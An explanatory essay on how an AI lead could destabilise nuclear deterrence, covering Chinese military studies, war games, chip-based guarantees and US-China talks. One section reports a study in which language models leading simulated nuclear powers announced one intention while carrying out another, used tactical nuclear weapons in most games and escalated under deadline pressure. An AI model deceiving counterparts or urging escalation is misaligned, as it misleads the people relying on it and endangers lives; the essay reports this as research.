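An officer who receives a warning of attack should assume in peacetime that it is false. In a severe crisis, with the same equipment, the officer should probably believe it, and will be wrong about one time in 11. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more, or who expected war that week, might have passed the warning on.

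A state that wants to exploit its lead in AI has to consider how its rival will protect itself. If the rival adopts a policy of launching its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, the leading state may face a higher risk of nuclear war than it did before it gained the lead.

### What Chinese military researchers fear

China is the clearest test of these arguments because it is second in AI and has a much smaller arsenal than the United States. In November 2026, Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI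 to make it much harder for the missiles to survive.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from the usual 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". If that happened, China might have less time to notice preparations for an attack, move its launchers or telephone Washington. The figure is a forecast of what the researchers fear, not a capability that the United States has demonstrated.

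*Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) adds that the review includes no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the newspaper that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

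China's responses include hiding its forces and helping its missiles get through. Besides building its new silo fields, it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Researchers have studied how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed, evade defences. President Xi also chaired a meeting on military uses of AI in July. Two military institutes published an analysis this year of the danger that AI will amplify false data, so Chinese researchers also worry about the kind of mistake Horowitz describes.

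AI cannot be the only reason for the build-up. Satellite images revealed the new silo fields in 2021, before today's language models existed, and American missile defences and precision weapons had worried Beijing for much longer. Military researchers may also exaggerate a threat that justifies their own work. But the studies are good evidence that some Chinese specialists take an American AI advantage seriously even though its size is uncertain. The newspaper suggested that their fear could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. If so, the fear may already be harming American security, even if the United States cannot actually find China's missiles.

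### Experiments with people and with language models

No government has yet faced a nuclear crisis with a known disadvantage in AI, so researchers have used games instead. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports the most relevant game with human players. Its 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a confrontation with another.

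Some teams had a cyber weapon that could attack the other side's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own command system was vulnerable to such an attack. The organisers ran four versions of the game, in which teams had the weapon, the vulnerability, both or neither.

Fear of being vulnerable made teams more inclined to delegate or automate the authority to fire nuclear weapons, as Horowitz's argument predicts, but it did not make them rush to use those weapons first. Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous because it encouraged teams to attack the other side's nuclear forces and command. In these games, the immediate push to attack came mainly from having an advantage, while the weaker side's response raised the risk of an accident.

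This design is more useful than that of the 2023 CSIS games, which varied only whether players knew the rival's level of AI. But players in a seminar room do not fear for their families, have slept normally and know that the game will end. They also decided in teams, so the study contains far fewer than 580 independent decisions. It tested a cyber weapon aimed at one target, which is narrower than a general lead in AI. The results are best used to compare the four conditions and are a poor guide to how often real leaders would attack.

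In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. The models could announce one intention and carry out another, and they explained their reasoning at length. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, but attacks on cities were rare. No model chose to give in, even when it was losing, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

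GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended crises but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline and it had little time left to avoid defeat. This resembles the commitment problem, in which a state fights because its position will soon be worse. The resemblance is weak evidence about human leaders. The models were trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy and may have been imitating it, and a simulated defeat does them no harm. Three models playing 21 games also provide much less variety than 21 pairs of governments would.

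The experiment is better evidence of what might happen if leaders asked such models for advice. A government that is behind and short of time could receive a fluent argument for escalating just when it is most ready to believe one. Newer models might advise differently from these three, so governments would have to test the ones they use.

### Ways to reassure a rival

A leading state that wants to avoid a preventive attack can try to make the weaker side less afraid of the future. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could keep its lead and would give up only the option of destroying its rivals, in return for a lower risk of war.

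A public promise is the simplest measure. Breaking it would damage the leader's reputation, so the leader has a reason to keep it. But in the earlier example, a dominant state could gain 0.1 by taking the last of its rival's share. If the damage to its reputation is only 0.05, an aggressive government will make the promise, wait until it is dominant and then break it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

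The leader who makes a promise may be sincere, but the next one may not be, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Great power may also change what the same leader wants. Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for a future president to trample on other countries' sovereignty. Some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Simpler proposals include writing respect for that sovereignty into the rules that guide an AI model's behaviour.

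Reassurance is easier if the weaker state is uncertain, because a partly credible promise can then be enough to prevent an attack. The state may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain it first, or that Washington would abuse it. In the model, the state attacks only if it puts the chance of losing everything at more than 80 per cent. If it is 95 per cent sure of each of the three points and treats them as independent, the combined chance is 86 per cent and it attacks. If reassurance lowers only its belief that Washington would abuse the advantage, to 85 per cent, the combined chance falls to 77 per cent and it waits.

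A private company's boast about overtaking every rival could weaken a government's assurances. Washington might say that it doesn't control such companies, but Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power.

AI chips might let rival states give each other firmer guarantees than speeches can. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each chip, which could prove what the chip had been used for or restrict what it could do. Rivals would not have to trust each other's designs, because each bloc could supply its own processor and the device would lock unless the two agreed. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices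 had been tampered with, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if only 100 had been, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Inspections like this are better for detecting a large secret project than for preventing theft, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a model.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed on broad principles. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Noude reports that no official discussions followed on how to put this into practice. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Global Times reported that the first talks took place in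 September as part of trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

That month, a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both sides to prepare for a situation that such talks might address, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In this scenario, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and the targeted government has only minutes to decide whether the other government attacked it.

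When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two sides agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. They do not limit either country's AI, and nobody can verify or enforce them. She notes that they leave the balance of AI power unchanged.

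A working communication channel could still prevent some wars, because an official who can ask Beijing about a strange intrusion and get a prompt answer is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The channel would do much less about the commitment problem, in which the weaker side fully understands the stronger one but fears what it will do later. Public statements can make that fear worse. Lonergan quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which gives a rival reason to expect the worst if it loses.

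Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also gave a looser version in the same interview, in which no *major* military operation should start without a human. A drone that steers itself on to a target after losing contact with its pilot might break the first rule but would usually satisfy the second.

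*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding sets no minimum time for a human to decide, so a president with 90 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would technically comply. Setting a minimum, or agreeing on which incidents require a call, would more directly address what Chinese researchers fear. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
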